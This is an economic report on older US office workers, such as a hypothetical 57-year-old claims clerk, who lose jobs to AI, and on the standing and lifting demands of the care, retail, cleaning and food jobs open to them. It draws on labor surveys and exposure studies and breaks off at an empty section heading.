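# Older workers displaced by AI and the shift toward physical service jobs

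## The question and the terms it needs

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closes, moves, abolishes the position or has too little work. Much of what economists know about it comes from studies of factory workers. AI can now do a large share of desk work, so office workers may be the next to lose jobs this way. Many of the jobs that AI leaves to people involve standing, lifting and caring for others. For office workers of about 50 and over, the physical demands of these jobs can be as much of a problem as the change of occupation.

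A hypothetical 57-year-old woman processes insurance claims. She checks claim forms, works out what the company owes, calls policyholders for missing details and enters the results in a database. In the US Department of Labor's profile of the job, O*NET OnLine's *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*, 91% of respondents report sitting continually or almost continually. The work usually requires a high school diploma and up to a year of learning on the job, and the median pay in 2024 was $48,450. Women hold 84% of these jobs, according to Insurance Business' *AI is coming for insurance professionals*. This clerk has arthritis in both knees. She can sit all day but can stand for only about two hours, which has never mattered much at her desk. Then her employer gives the claims work to an AI system and eliminates her job, and the openings near her home are in home care and shops.

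Her employer's decision is plausible. Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 positions across Europe from a staff of more than 22,000, and cites AI as a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). Ergo, another German insurer, aims to cut about 1,000 jobs in Germany, partly because of AI. Allianz expects to make its cuts through severance agreements, early retirements and similar deals, so some of its older staff may go straight into retirement. The clerk gets no such offer. She also cannot count on finding a similar job elsewhere. Government projections on O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* show employment in her occupation falling between 2025 and 2035, although people who retire or move on will still leave some vacancies.

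### From the lost job to the next income

What she finds after the layoff depends on the vacancies within reach, how employers view a 57-year-old applicant, and how much of her knowledge of claims is useful in another occupation. Suppose a shop offers her a job that keeps her on her feet for six hours a shift. She can turn it down and keep searching while her savings shrink, or she can take it. If she takes it, either she cannot keep up and loses the job, or she keeps up and her knees get worse. Even if she never starts, losing her old job may itself damage her health. Worse health then limits her search, because the less time she can stand, the fewer jobs she can do.

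The sequence can end in a job, disability benefits, early retirement, or no income of her own. The main disability benefit in the United States, Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), pays a monthly sum to people who have worked and paid payroll taxes for long enough to qualify and who cannot do substantial work because of a health condition. Whether the clerk would get it depends on her age, schooling and past work as well as the condition of her knees. She is 57 and cannot claim a Social Security retirement pension until she is 62.

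AI can also change an older worker's career without a layoff. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes three routes. AI may take over a worker's tasks, leaving the worker unemployed or out of the labor force. Pressure to learn the new tools may drive some people to quit, either to retire or to take a job they think AI will not affect. Or AI may make people more productive and their work more interesting, so that they stay longer. In the brief's example, software that corrects grammar and checks facts could give an editor more time to develop stories, and demand for editors might even rise.

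The clerk is on the first of these routes. A 60-year-old colleague who retires rather than learn the new system is on the second. Because she quit, she may never be counted as a displaced worker, though she could end up just as short of money.

### What the terms cover

The official US definition of a displaced worker appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026). It covers wage and salary workers of 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, because there was not enough work, or because the employer abolished their position or shift. Every two years interviewers ask a national sample of households about the previous three calendar years. For 2023 to 2025 the count came to 7.4 million people. Of these, 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years, and the Bureau calls them "long-tenured". About 750,000 of the long-tenured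 were between 55 and 64, and another 327,000 were 65 or over. (An older worker is anyone of 50 or over unless a study sets another age, and many studies start at 55.)

The survey cannot show how many people lost their jobs to AI, because none of the reasons it lists for job loss mentions technology. A clerk replaced by software would most likely answer that her position was abolished, but so would someone who lost a job in an ordinary reorganization. That answer accounts for 44% of displacements among long-tenured workers. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so it does not count a freelance bookkeeper whose clients switch to an AI service.

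AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five such scores in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three are theoretical. One of these uses survey answers about whether AI applications relate to the abilities a job requires, and the other two use judgments of whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half. The remaining two scores are observed, based on records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranked every occupation on each score, took the median rank for the theoretical scores and the median for the observed ones, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure groups.

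The categories are relative, and the Bureau warns that they forecast neither employment nor wages. A clerk in a "very high" occupation may keep her job for years, and a cook in a "low" one can lose his when the restaurant goes bankrupt. The theoretical scores also assume that AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, so they are a better guide to which jobs AI will affect first than to how much of each job it can do now.

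A physical service job is an in-person service job that people do mostly standing, walking or lifting, such as home care, cleaning, food service or retail stocking. The term excludes construction and factory work, which are physical but not services, and call-center work, which is a service done sitting down. Job titles are an imperfect guide, because a cashier who stands through every shift has a physical service job, but the case is much less clear for a cashier who has a stool. Many people like this kind of work and find meaning in it, so "physical" is not a criticism, and the question for the clerk is only whether her body can handle the work.

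### Losing a seated job

Robots and AI reach almost opposite ends of the labor market. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, built a robot counterpart to an existing AI exposure index. They listed 16 things that robots might do, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities. Adding up the ratings for ability $a$ gives a relatedness score $R_a$. An occupation's raw exposure is then the average of these scores over all abilities, weighted by how much each ability matters in that occupation:

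$$\text{exposure}_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a\, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}$$

The weight $w_{oa}$ is the importance of ability $a$ in occupation $o$ multiplied by the level of that ability the occupation requires. Across 22 job families, the rankings by robot exposure and by AI exposure have a correlation of −0.93. In the table, zero is the average occupation and one unit is one standard deviation.

| Job family | Robot exposure | AI exposure |
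|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Building and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |

The clerk's family and the factory worker's have nearly opposite scores on AI and robots. Cleaning, food service and care all score below average on AI. Shop work is split, since selling belongs to a family that includes telemarketers and scores high on AI, while stocking shelves is manual work. Sartor and colleagues present the robot scores as an upper bound on where physical automation could go. The scores leave out cost, safety rules and what robots can do now, so the table cannot show how soon a machine might take over the cleaning.

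Exposed jobs are also easier on the body. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, scored 754 US occupations on 21 working conditions, including hazards, outdoor work, repetitive motion and lack of control over one's tasks. Occupations with more AI exposure had fewer of these conditions. The gap shrank considerably after Yu controlled for physical demands, required preparation and wages, and on one of the two exposure measures it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the difference seems to arise because exposed jobs are mostly done sitting down, require more schooling and pay better.

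Earlier waves of job loss ran the other way. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, describe how automation from the 1970s replaced repetitive manual work, mostly in factories, and import competition closed more plants. A man who lost an assembly-line job at 55 had been on his feet until the day it ended. The warehouse or cleaning job he found next might pay far less, but it asked for something that he had just shown he could do. A desk job gives no such proof. It can hide a bad back or bad knees for decades, and some people are at desks precisely because they could not manage anything else. Among workers who lose seated jobs there should therefore be some for whom physical work was never possible. Pizzinelli and Tavares report a pattern that fits. People in jobs where AI is likely to replace labor report more physical difficulties than people in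 jobs where it is likely to assist them, although few in either group do heavy work. (The explanation they offer is a different one, that higher pay buys better health.)

The typical displaced desk worker ought to fare better than the factory record suggests, even if the clerk's own case is harder. Years on a production line wear the body down, so the average claims clerk probably reaches 57 in better health than the average machine operator, with more schooling and more practice with computers. Factory closures could also ruin a whole town's economy, whereas back-office jobs exist in every industry and in cities and small towns alike.

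*Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026) gives a more precise reason for care. Vu and Yin compared 722 local labor markets in the United States to see how industrial robots affected employment between 1993 and 2014. Employment fell by similar amounts for workers with and without disabilities, 3.4 and 3.7 percentage points respectively. But among those with disabilities, people with impaired sight or hearing lost about 5.5 points, while people with cognitive difficulties showed no significant loss. Vu and Yin conclude that the effect depends on the match between a person's particular limitation and the tasks the machines take over. AI takes over different tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same people to be the most vulnerable. The clerk's knees had nothing to do with losing her job, but they matter when she considers which of the remaining jobs she could do.

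Seated jobs have been lost before. Word processors displaced typists and spreadsheets displaced bookkeepers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office* (2026) describes, and many women without college degrees ended up in retail, hospitality and healthcare jobs that tend to be physically demanding and badly paid. This history is a closer guide for the clerk than the factory one, but it also needs adjusting. Those changes came gradually, and many women responded by going to college and moving into fields such as accounting and human resources, which AI now threatens. A degree also takes a long time to pay off for someone with perhaps ten working years left. Studies of that period also tend to track pay and occupation. Pizzinelli and Tavares follow whether each generation moved into better-paid or worse-paid work, which doesn't show whether people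 could physically manage their new jobs.

### Three tests

What happens to a displaced older worker depends on three things. The first is whether she can get one of the available jobs, which requires a vacancy within reach and an employer willing to hire her. The second is whether she can do the job without harm. She has to be able to bear the standing and lifting for years, and a trial shift is little evidence of that. The third, if she can't get a job or can't do it safely, is whether she receives enough money to live on before her savings run out.

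A worker is stranded when she is out of work, or in work that damages her health, and has neither a feasible job to go to nor adequate income support. A feasible job is one that passes the first two tests. Failing one of those tests is not enough to leave someone stranded. If the clerk can do none of the jobs near her but draws an SSDI benefit that covers her bills, she is not stranded. If she takes a home care job that makes her knees swell every night and cannot afford to stop, she is stranded, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics would count her as reemployed. Someone who retires early may or may not be stranded. A clerk who stops work at 57 with the mortgage paid and a husband still earning is not, but one who has only six months' savings to live on is.

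## Whether AI is already pushing older workers out

AI has probably begun to cut short some older workers' careers in the United States, but the effect so far is small and appears in household surveys, not in company payrolls. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people 55 and over in AI-exposed jobs were less likely than others to stop working. Most of that difference has since disappeared. Yet large employers have about as many older workers in exposed jobs as one would expect from the growth of their other jobs. Both findings can be true, because the first measures how likely people are to stop working and the second measures how many older workers large employers have.

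### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off staff find new work, tallies the job cuts employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), and gave AI as the reason for 28% of them (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of all announced cuts, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). That was up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025, *Challenger Report*).

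Job cuts are also rising in insurance, where the hypothetical claims clerk works. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their most in any month on record, and their total for the year is more than double that of 2025, Blumenfeld reports.

These numbers are a weak guide to what AI has done. They record the reasons employers give, which nobody checks independently (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). A company cutting jobs to save money may prefer to blame AI. The numbers also vary widely from month to month. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May (CME Group, 2026) and about 21,000 in November, but for fewer than 9,000 in August, September and October combined. A few large companies can therefore shape the total for the year. Some of the cuts also lie well in the future. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs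 to 2030.

From 2023 to 2025, employers attributed about 72,000 announced job cuts to AI. Even if those attributions are all accurate, the total is small compared with the 7.4 million displaced workers the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted over the same three years. The number of jobs lost to AI could be higher, since many employers never announce their layoffs or never mention AI when they do. The announcements also leave out the ages of the people affected, so measuring the effect on older workers requires other data.

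### The exposed jobs that older people hold

Workers near retirement hold jobs that are, on average, as exposed to AI as those of mid-career workers, according to the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. But AI can make an exposed worker either more productive or unnecessary. Pizzinelli and Tavares separate these two cases with a second rating, which estimates how much people will want a human in charge of the work even when AI could do much of it. The rating is higher for jobs that involve meeting people in person, answering for mistakes, making independent decisions or protecting someone's health and safety. It also takes into account the physical setting and the years of training.

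Lawyers, judges and legal assistants show how the rating works. All three mostly find information, read difficult texts and write, so their exposure is nearly the same. Lawyers and judges rate high because clients want a person to answer for legal advice and few people would accept a verdict from a machine. Legal assistants rate low because their work is more routine and less is at stake. Pizzinelli and Tavares split the occupations at the median on both scales. AI should complement workers in highly exposed jobs that need a human in charge, and it can replace workers in highly exposed jobs that don't. The remaining jobs have low exposure.

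Older workers look relatively safe under this division. Among men with the same level of education, those 55 and over hold a larger share of the jobs that AI complements than younger men do, and a smaller share of the jobs that it can replace. The same holds for women. People tend to move into jobs that AI complements as their careers advance. These jobs also pay more and allow more work from home, which older people value, although they are more stressful.

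Behind the average is a large gap by education, especially among older workers. People with a college degree are far more likely to hold a job that AI complements. A 60-year-old lawyer and a 60-year-old claims clerk may be about equally exposed to AI, but the clerk's work is much closer to the legal assistant's. The clerk follows set rules, handles standard forms and passes hard cases to a superior. The lawyer's protection depends on people's reluctance to let AI act alone, which may weaken as they get used to it, and on the lawyer learning to use AI well.

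Before AI, older workers were also less likely than younger ones to go from a job into unemployment, but those who did took longer to find another job. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the search now takes workers of 35 and over about five weeks longer. A small rise in job loss is therefore more serious for a 57-year-old than for a 27-year-old.

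### Who is out of work a year later

The most direct evidence on older workers comes from a June 2026 study by the economist Geoffrey Sanzenbacher for the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The survey interviews each household for four months, and again for the same four months a year later. Sanzenbacher looked at whether people aged 55 and over who were employees at their fourth interview were still working at their last, 12 months after.

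The people in his sample had their fourth interview between January 2014 and April 2025. He left out anyone whose last interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021, when the pandemic disrupted employment. He also left out anyone whose year included the launch of ChatGPT, so that everyone remaining falls clearly before or after it.

He measured exposure to AI with an index from Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University. The index runs from 0 to 100 and combines ratings of how much time language models could save on a job's tasks, how well those tasks suit machine learning, and how far AI can imitate the abilities the job requires. Web designers score 100 and hospital orderlies 4.2. The sample average is 54, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

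Sanzenbacher then estimated the probability that a person has stopped working. In simplified form, the model is

$$\Pr(\text{not working a year later}) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta E + \gamma E \cdot \text{Post} + \delta X)$$

Here $E$ is the exposure score of the person's occupation, and $\text{Post}$ is 1 for people who entered the comparison after the launch of ChatGPT and 0 for everyone else. $X$ is a set of personal and job characteristics such as education and pay, and $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. $\beta$ measures the difference between more and less exposed jobs before the launch, and $\gamma$ measures how that difference changed afterward. The table gives the results in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

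| Situation a year later | Difference before ChatGPT | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Not working, for any reason | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed and looking for work | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Neither working nor looking | −0.54 | +0.28 |
| Retired | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Before ChatGPT, older people in exposed jobs were less likely to stop working than similar people in less exposed jobs. That difference has since nearly disappeared. Among 1,000 older workers whose jobs are one standard deviation more exposed than average, about five more are out of work after a year than the old pattern would predict, including about three more who are looking for a job. Both increases are statistically significant at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard. The rise in people neither working nor looking is not significant at that level, and retirement has hardly changed.

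Sanzenbacher used the model to predict how many older workers in six occupations would stop working within a year.

| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

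The predicted exit rate rises by more than a quarter for programmers and by more than a fifth for accountants, but it barely changes for painters. Older programmers are still less likely to stop working than older painters or home health aides. Programmers earn more, have more schooling and do less physical work, all of which tend to lengthen careers. Across the whole sample, 11.7% of older workers in the more exposed half of jobs had stopped working a year later, compared with 14.1% in the less exposed half. An accountant who loses her job and becomes a home health aide therefore moves into an occupation where older people are still more likely to stop working.

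It is unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Sanzenbacher notes that cuts to government research funding may have fallen hardest on exposed jobs, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. A boom in AI start-ups could have the opposite effect if it is temporarily supporting employment in those jobs. There is also a long gap between his two periods. Most people in the earlier group had their final interview before the pandemic, while the later group starts in December 2022. Remote work spread and interest rates rose in between. If either change hurt exposed jobs more than others, the estimated effect of AI would include that harm. The data also don't show whether a person's employer used AI.

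### Older workers on company payrolls

Payroll records look more reassuring. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their study of data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month, at firms that appear in the records throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked the number of workers of each age in each group.

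They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Firms have mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers. Among workers aged 50 and over, headcount grew only 0.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, a difference well within the margin of error. Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

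Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach in a classroom, which is most of what new graduates bring to a job. Older workers also rely on judgment built up through practice, and employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in occupations that depend more on such experience. The researchers also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to estimate whether AI mostly replaces or assists workers in each occupation. Where people mostly use it to automate tasks, employment of the youngest workers has fallen sharply, but employment of workers aged 50 and over has hardly changed. Where people mostly use it to assist them, employment of the older group has grown slightly faster than elsewhere.

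In occupations with few college graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, and the researchers suggest that experience may protect workers less there. The claims clerk's job belongs to this group because it usually requires only a high school diploma, but at 57 she is far above the ages at which the gap appears.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Employment in exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic and was already weakening before ChatGPT. Accounting for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree halves the estimate for the youngest group. The gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, than in the payroll records. These doubts mostly concern young workers. For older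 workers, the main question is whether the payroll data could have detected a change as small as the one Sanzenbacher found.

### How both results can hold

The two studies use different baselines. Sanzenbacher found that older workers in exposed jobs used to be ahead of similar workers elsewhere and are now roughly level with them. The payroll comparison measures job growth since November 2022, so it will show little difference between two groups that have been level since then. Only a comparison with the years before 2022 would reveal that one group had lost an advantage.

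A headcount can also stay the same while more people lose their jobs. Suppose an insurer employs 100 bookkeepers aged 50 or over. In a normal year ten leave, and ten others join the firm or turn 50 while working there. If twelve leave the next year and twelve replace them, the insurer still employs 100, but two more people have left than in a normal year. Sanzenbacher counts the older people who end up out of work, while the payroll figure counts the jobs that older people fill.

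The rate at which workers leave their employers has fallen since 2022 for every age group, in jobs both more and less exposed to AI, which seems to contradict this account. But this rate comes from payroll records, which don't show where people go when they leave, and many go straight to another job. When few companies are hiring, fewer people change employers, so departures can fall even if more of those who leave become unemployed.

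The payroll study is strong evidence against a mass displacement of older workers, but weak evidence against a modest one. The most exposed fifth of workers score above 70 on Sanzenbacher's index and the least exposed fifth score below 30, a gap of more than two standard deviations. His estimate therefore implies roughly 1.1 extra exits a year for every 100 older workers in the most exposed group. Over the three and a half years that the payroll study covers, that would add up to about 4% of the group if nobody replaced them. A loss of that size is within the payroll study's margin of error for workers of 50 and over, which runs from a shortfall of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 5.

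Differences in which workers the two datasets cover explain less than one might expect. The payroll sample leaves out firms that closed during the period and part-time workers, who make up a sizable share of people in their sixties. It also has few firms with fewer than ten employees. Sanzenbacher's survey includes all of these groups, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added part-time workers or firms that had come and gone, their results were similar. The age bands may matter more. The payroll group starts at 50, and people in their early fifties are less likely to be able to afford to retire. If exits are rising mostly among people over 60, including people in their fifties will dilute the increase.

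### Dismissal, or leaving to avoid the new tools

An older worker may leave a job exposed to AI because her employer dismisses her or because she would rather stop working than learn to work with AI. Sanzenbacher's results fit dismissal better, since unemployment has risen and retirement has not. They are not conclusive, because unemployment figures include people who quit and are looking for jobs that AI will not affect, and exclude dismissed workers who have stopped searching.

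The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College reports that in a 2025 survey by AARP, an organization for older Americans, 28% of workers aged 55 and over saw AI only as a threat and 18% saw it only as an opportunity. In another survey, 18% of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, a far smaller share than among people in their thirties and forties. But the figure was 42% among senior decision makers aged 55 and over. People who control their own work may find it easier to adopt AI than people whose managers impose it on them.

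The personal computer offers a precedent for both reactions. Friedberg's *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (2003) found that frequent computer users had more reason to keep working and tended to have longer careers. Hudomiet and Willis's *Computerization, Obsolescence and the Length of Working Life* (2022) studied occupations from the mid-1980s onward and found that where computers arrived early, older workers learned the new skills more slowly and their wages grew less. According to Pizzinelli and Tavares's summary of the findings, these workers were also temporarily more likely to leave the labor force. The pressure to adopt computers may have led some of them to retire early.

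Friedberg's result is encouraging, but it may be partly because workers who already planned to stay were more likely to learn computers. Someone who plans to retire next year has little reason to master a new system. The wave of departures that Hudomiet and Willis found was temporary, and most of today's older workers have used computers for decades, which Pizzinelli and Tavares think could make AI easier for them to learn. That helps workers whose jobs AI complements, but not the claims clerk, whose employer gave her work to the AI system.

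Computers also shrank office work by keeping young people out of it, as AI seems to be doing now. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of women working in routine office and sales jobs, such as secretary, bookkeeper or cashier, fell by more than 7 percentage points, while the share of men fell by just over 1. Men born between 1955 and 1964, already in mid-career in 2000, saw hardly any decline, but men born 20 years later left these jobs in large numbers. Autor and Dorn found a similar pattern in routine jobs of all kinds between 1980 and 2005, according to Pizzinelli and Tavares. As these occupations shrank, their workforces aged faster than those of other occupations. Workers who left before 30 often moved into better-paid professional work, while older workers more often moved into lower-paid manual jobs.

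## What physical service jobs ask of the body and do to it

If AI shrinks office work as computers did, many of the new openings will be in care. Home care aides are on their feet for about two thirds of the working day and hotel cleaners for nearly all of it, and hardly anyone in either job can choose to sit. Many people in their late fifties could manage this, at least for a while. But about one in four workers who are healthy in their mid-fifties soon develops a condition that makes work harder. People who do physical work also have more back pain and knee arthritis than people who sit at work. They may also have more heart disease, though researchers disagree about this.

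### Where the jobs are growing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the US will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. Axios's *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that home health and personal care aides account for 847,300 of them, or about one in seven. These aides help older and disabled people wash, dress, eat and move around, and many also cook and clean. Over the same period, office and administrative support, which includes claims clerks, is projected to lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other group.

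Some desk work is growing too. The Bureau projects 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI systems, but many of these require a degree that the clerk does not have. Retail trade, however, loses about 27,500 jobs by 2035 as more people buy online. Growth in physical service jobs is therefore mostly in care, although shops and restaurants will keep hiring to replace workers who leave.

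According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the report for June, health care gained an average of 38,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Social assistance, which includes home help for older and disabled people, gained 16,000 a month. Total employment grew by 36,000 a month, so the rest of the economy lost about 18,000 jobs a month. The health care total includes nurses, doctors and hospital managers, so not all of those jobs are physical or open to newcomers.

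Other physical work has been less steady. Employment in leisure and hospitality barely changed in the first half of 2026, then grew strongly in August, according to Gould's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026). Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that couriers and messengers gained 71,000 jobs between February and October, while employment in social assistance and retail hardly changed in October. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall in November, although economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

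The ten-year projections assume that technology will improve at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology improves much faster, in which case office jobs could disappear sooner than projected. Because the projections assume full employment, they cannot show a decade in which displaced clerks fail to find work. The projected growth in care jobs is more reliable because it comes mainly from an aging population with more chronic illness.

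Service work has grown at the expense of routine work before. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market*, found that the share of US working hours spent in service occupations, such as cleaners, cooks, security guards and home health aides, rose by 30% between 1980 and 2005, after decades of being flat or falling. Growth was fastest in the places that had specialized most in routine work. They argued that computers had made routine tasks cheap, and that workers without degrees had moved into jobs machines could not do because someone had to be there in person.

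Robots could eventually reduce the number of these jobs too. The robot exposure scores of Sartor and colleagues suggest that a 57-year-old who needs about ten more years of work is more likely to get them in care than in cleaning. A machine that takes over only part of her job, including the lifting, might even help her.

### What counts as light work

US agencies grade jobs by the strength they require, based on how much weight a worker has to lift or carry, for how much of the day, and in some cases how long she stands. The table gives the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels*, simplified to the weight lifted for up to a third of the day.

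| Grade | Weight lifted for up to a third of the day | Standing | Share of workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | Up to 10 pounds | At most a third of the day | 30.3% |
| Light | Up to 25 pounds | Any amount | 33.7% |
| Medium | 26 to 50 pounds | Any amount | 29.1% |
| Heavy | 51 to 100 pounds | Any amount | 6.2% |
| Very heavy | More than 100 pounds | Any amount | 0.7% |

Lifting smaller weights more often can also raise a job's grade. A job that requires lifting between 11 and 25 pounds for more than a third of the day is medium, even if the worker never lifts anything heavier. Standing can raise a job from sedentary to light but no further.

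"Light" is therefore a misleading word for someone with bad knees. A restaurant host who carries nothing heavier than menus, but does so on her feet all evening, has a light job. So do most waiters. The grade says little about the hours spent standing, which is the clerk's problem, because she can lift 20 pounds without trouble but can stand for only about two hours. Even a sedentary job might be too much for her. In an eight-hour day, a third is two hours and 40 minutes. (The same grades help decide claims for disability benefits, where this difference between lifting and standing can matter a great deal.)

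### Hours on one's feet

The figures on job demands come from the Occupational Requirements Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers what their jobs require. About 7,000 establishments responded to the 2024 round and supplied some 26,100 observations, according to *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024). The survey does not measure what workers are able to do. Because it samples establishments, it presumably misses many aides whom families hire directly.

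The table draws on the Bureau of Labor Statistics profiles *Office and administrative support occupations*, *Personal care aides*, *Retail salespersons*, *Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance occupations* and *Maids and housekeeping cleaners*, and on its profile of food preparation and serving. The figures for maids and housekeepers are from 2024 and the rest are from 2025. The hours assume an eight-hour day.

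| Occupation | Share of day standing | Hours standing | Must stoop, kneel or crouch | Can choose to sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 17.8% | 1.4 | 21.1% | 76.9% |
| Personal care aides | 65.4% | 5.2 | 97.1% | 1.3% |
| Retail salespersons | 83.0% | 6.6 | 85.1% | 4.1% |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 88.9% | 7.1 | 96.8% | 2.3% |
| Food preparation and serving | 97.2% | 7.8 | 76.1% | 1.4% |
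| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 97.9% | 7.8 | Over 95% | Under 0.5% |

"Standing" here includes walking, climbing, kneeling and crouching, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sit and stand*. The survey counts time as sitting when workers can choose between sitting and standing, so office staff may stand for longer than 1.4 hours, but only by choice. In the physical jobs, nearly all standing is required.

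The average US worker stands for 55.1% of the workday, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *On average, workers spent 44.9 percent of the workday sitting in 2025* (2026). Personal care aides are closer to that average than cleaners or waiters are. Chefs and head cooks stand for 88.8% of the day, about as much as cleaners, so a cook promoted to head cook still spends most of the day standing.

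Home care is harder on the body than it first appears because of the movements aides make while on their feet. About 70% of personal care aides have to climb stairs, compared with 6% of retail salespersons. Nearly all of them have to stoop, kneel or crouch, for example to help a client put on shoes. These movements hurt an arthritic knee most. Hotel cleaners are on their feet for almost the whole shift, but about 80% of maids and housekeepers can take a short unscheduled break, compared with only 40% of aides. Some aides also have to drive between clients, which gives them time to sit but rules out people who can't drive.

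Shorter shifts help, but people in food service, who worked an average of only 6.4 hours a day in 2020, stood for 6.2 of them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers spent an average of 57.3 percent of the workday standing* (2021). Even half of such a shift would put the clerk over her two hours. In home care, a three-hour visit would keep her standing for just under two hours, if her client were typical. She might manage one visit a day, though the stairs could still be too much for her, and three hours' pay is much less than her salary was.

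### How much there is to lift

About 80% of office and administrative support jobs were sedentary in 2024, and another 14% involved light work. The sedentary share is higher in the specialized clerical occupations closest to the clerk's, at 99% for billing and posting clerks and 98% for bookkeeping clerks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Shop and kitchen jobs are more physically demanding. In 2024, 64% of retail salespersons had light or sedentary jobs, almost all of them light, so roughly a third had medium or heavier jobs. The shares were about the same for cashiers. Stocking shelves is harder, since 75% of stockers and order fillers have medium jobs. Cooks are in between. *The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work*, which combines the survey with official employment counts, reports that 57% of restaurant cooks and 64% of fast-food cooks do medium work and none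 have sedentary jobs. These figures are averages over many workplaces, so working in a shoe shop may be much less demanding than working in a garden center.

In healthcare support, which includes home health aides, nursing assistants and dental assistants, 43% of jobs were light in 2024 and fewer than 10% were sedentary, so roughly half required at least medium strength. Care is harder to grade by strength because a person is more awkward to lift than a box. A patient may grab the aide's arm or lose her balance, and the aide often has to bend over a bed to reach her. *Lifting requirements for hospital nurse*, from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, notes that researchers have therefore recommended that nobody lift more than 35 pounds of a patient's weight by hand. Moving an adult who cannot stand would usually exceed that limit unless the aide had a hoist or a colleague to help.

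Ohio State University's *Did you know…* describes a survey in which 38% of home care aides had no access to equipment for moving clients. A fifth had back pain at least once a week, and 26% thought that their back pain came from work. The equipment finding is more informative than the pain figures, which come without a comparison group. Back pain is common in the general population, so the figures do not show how much of the aides' pain the job caused.

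### Jobs that are quick to learn and done sitting down

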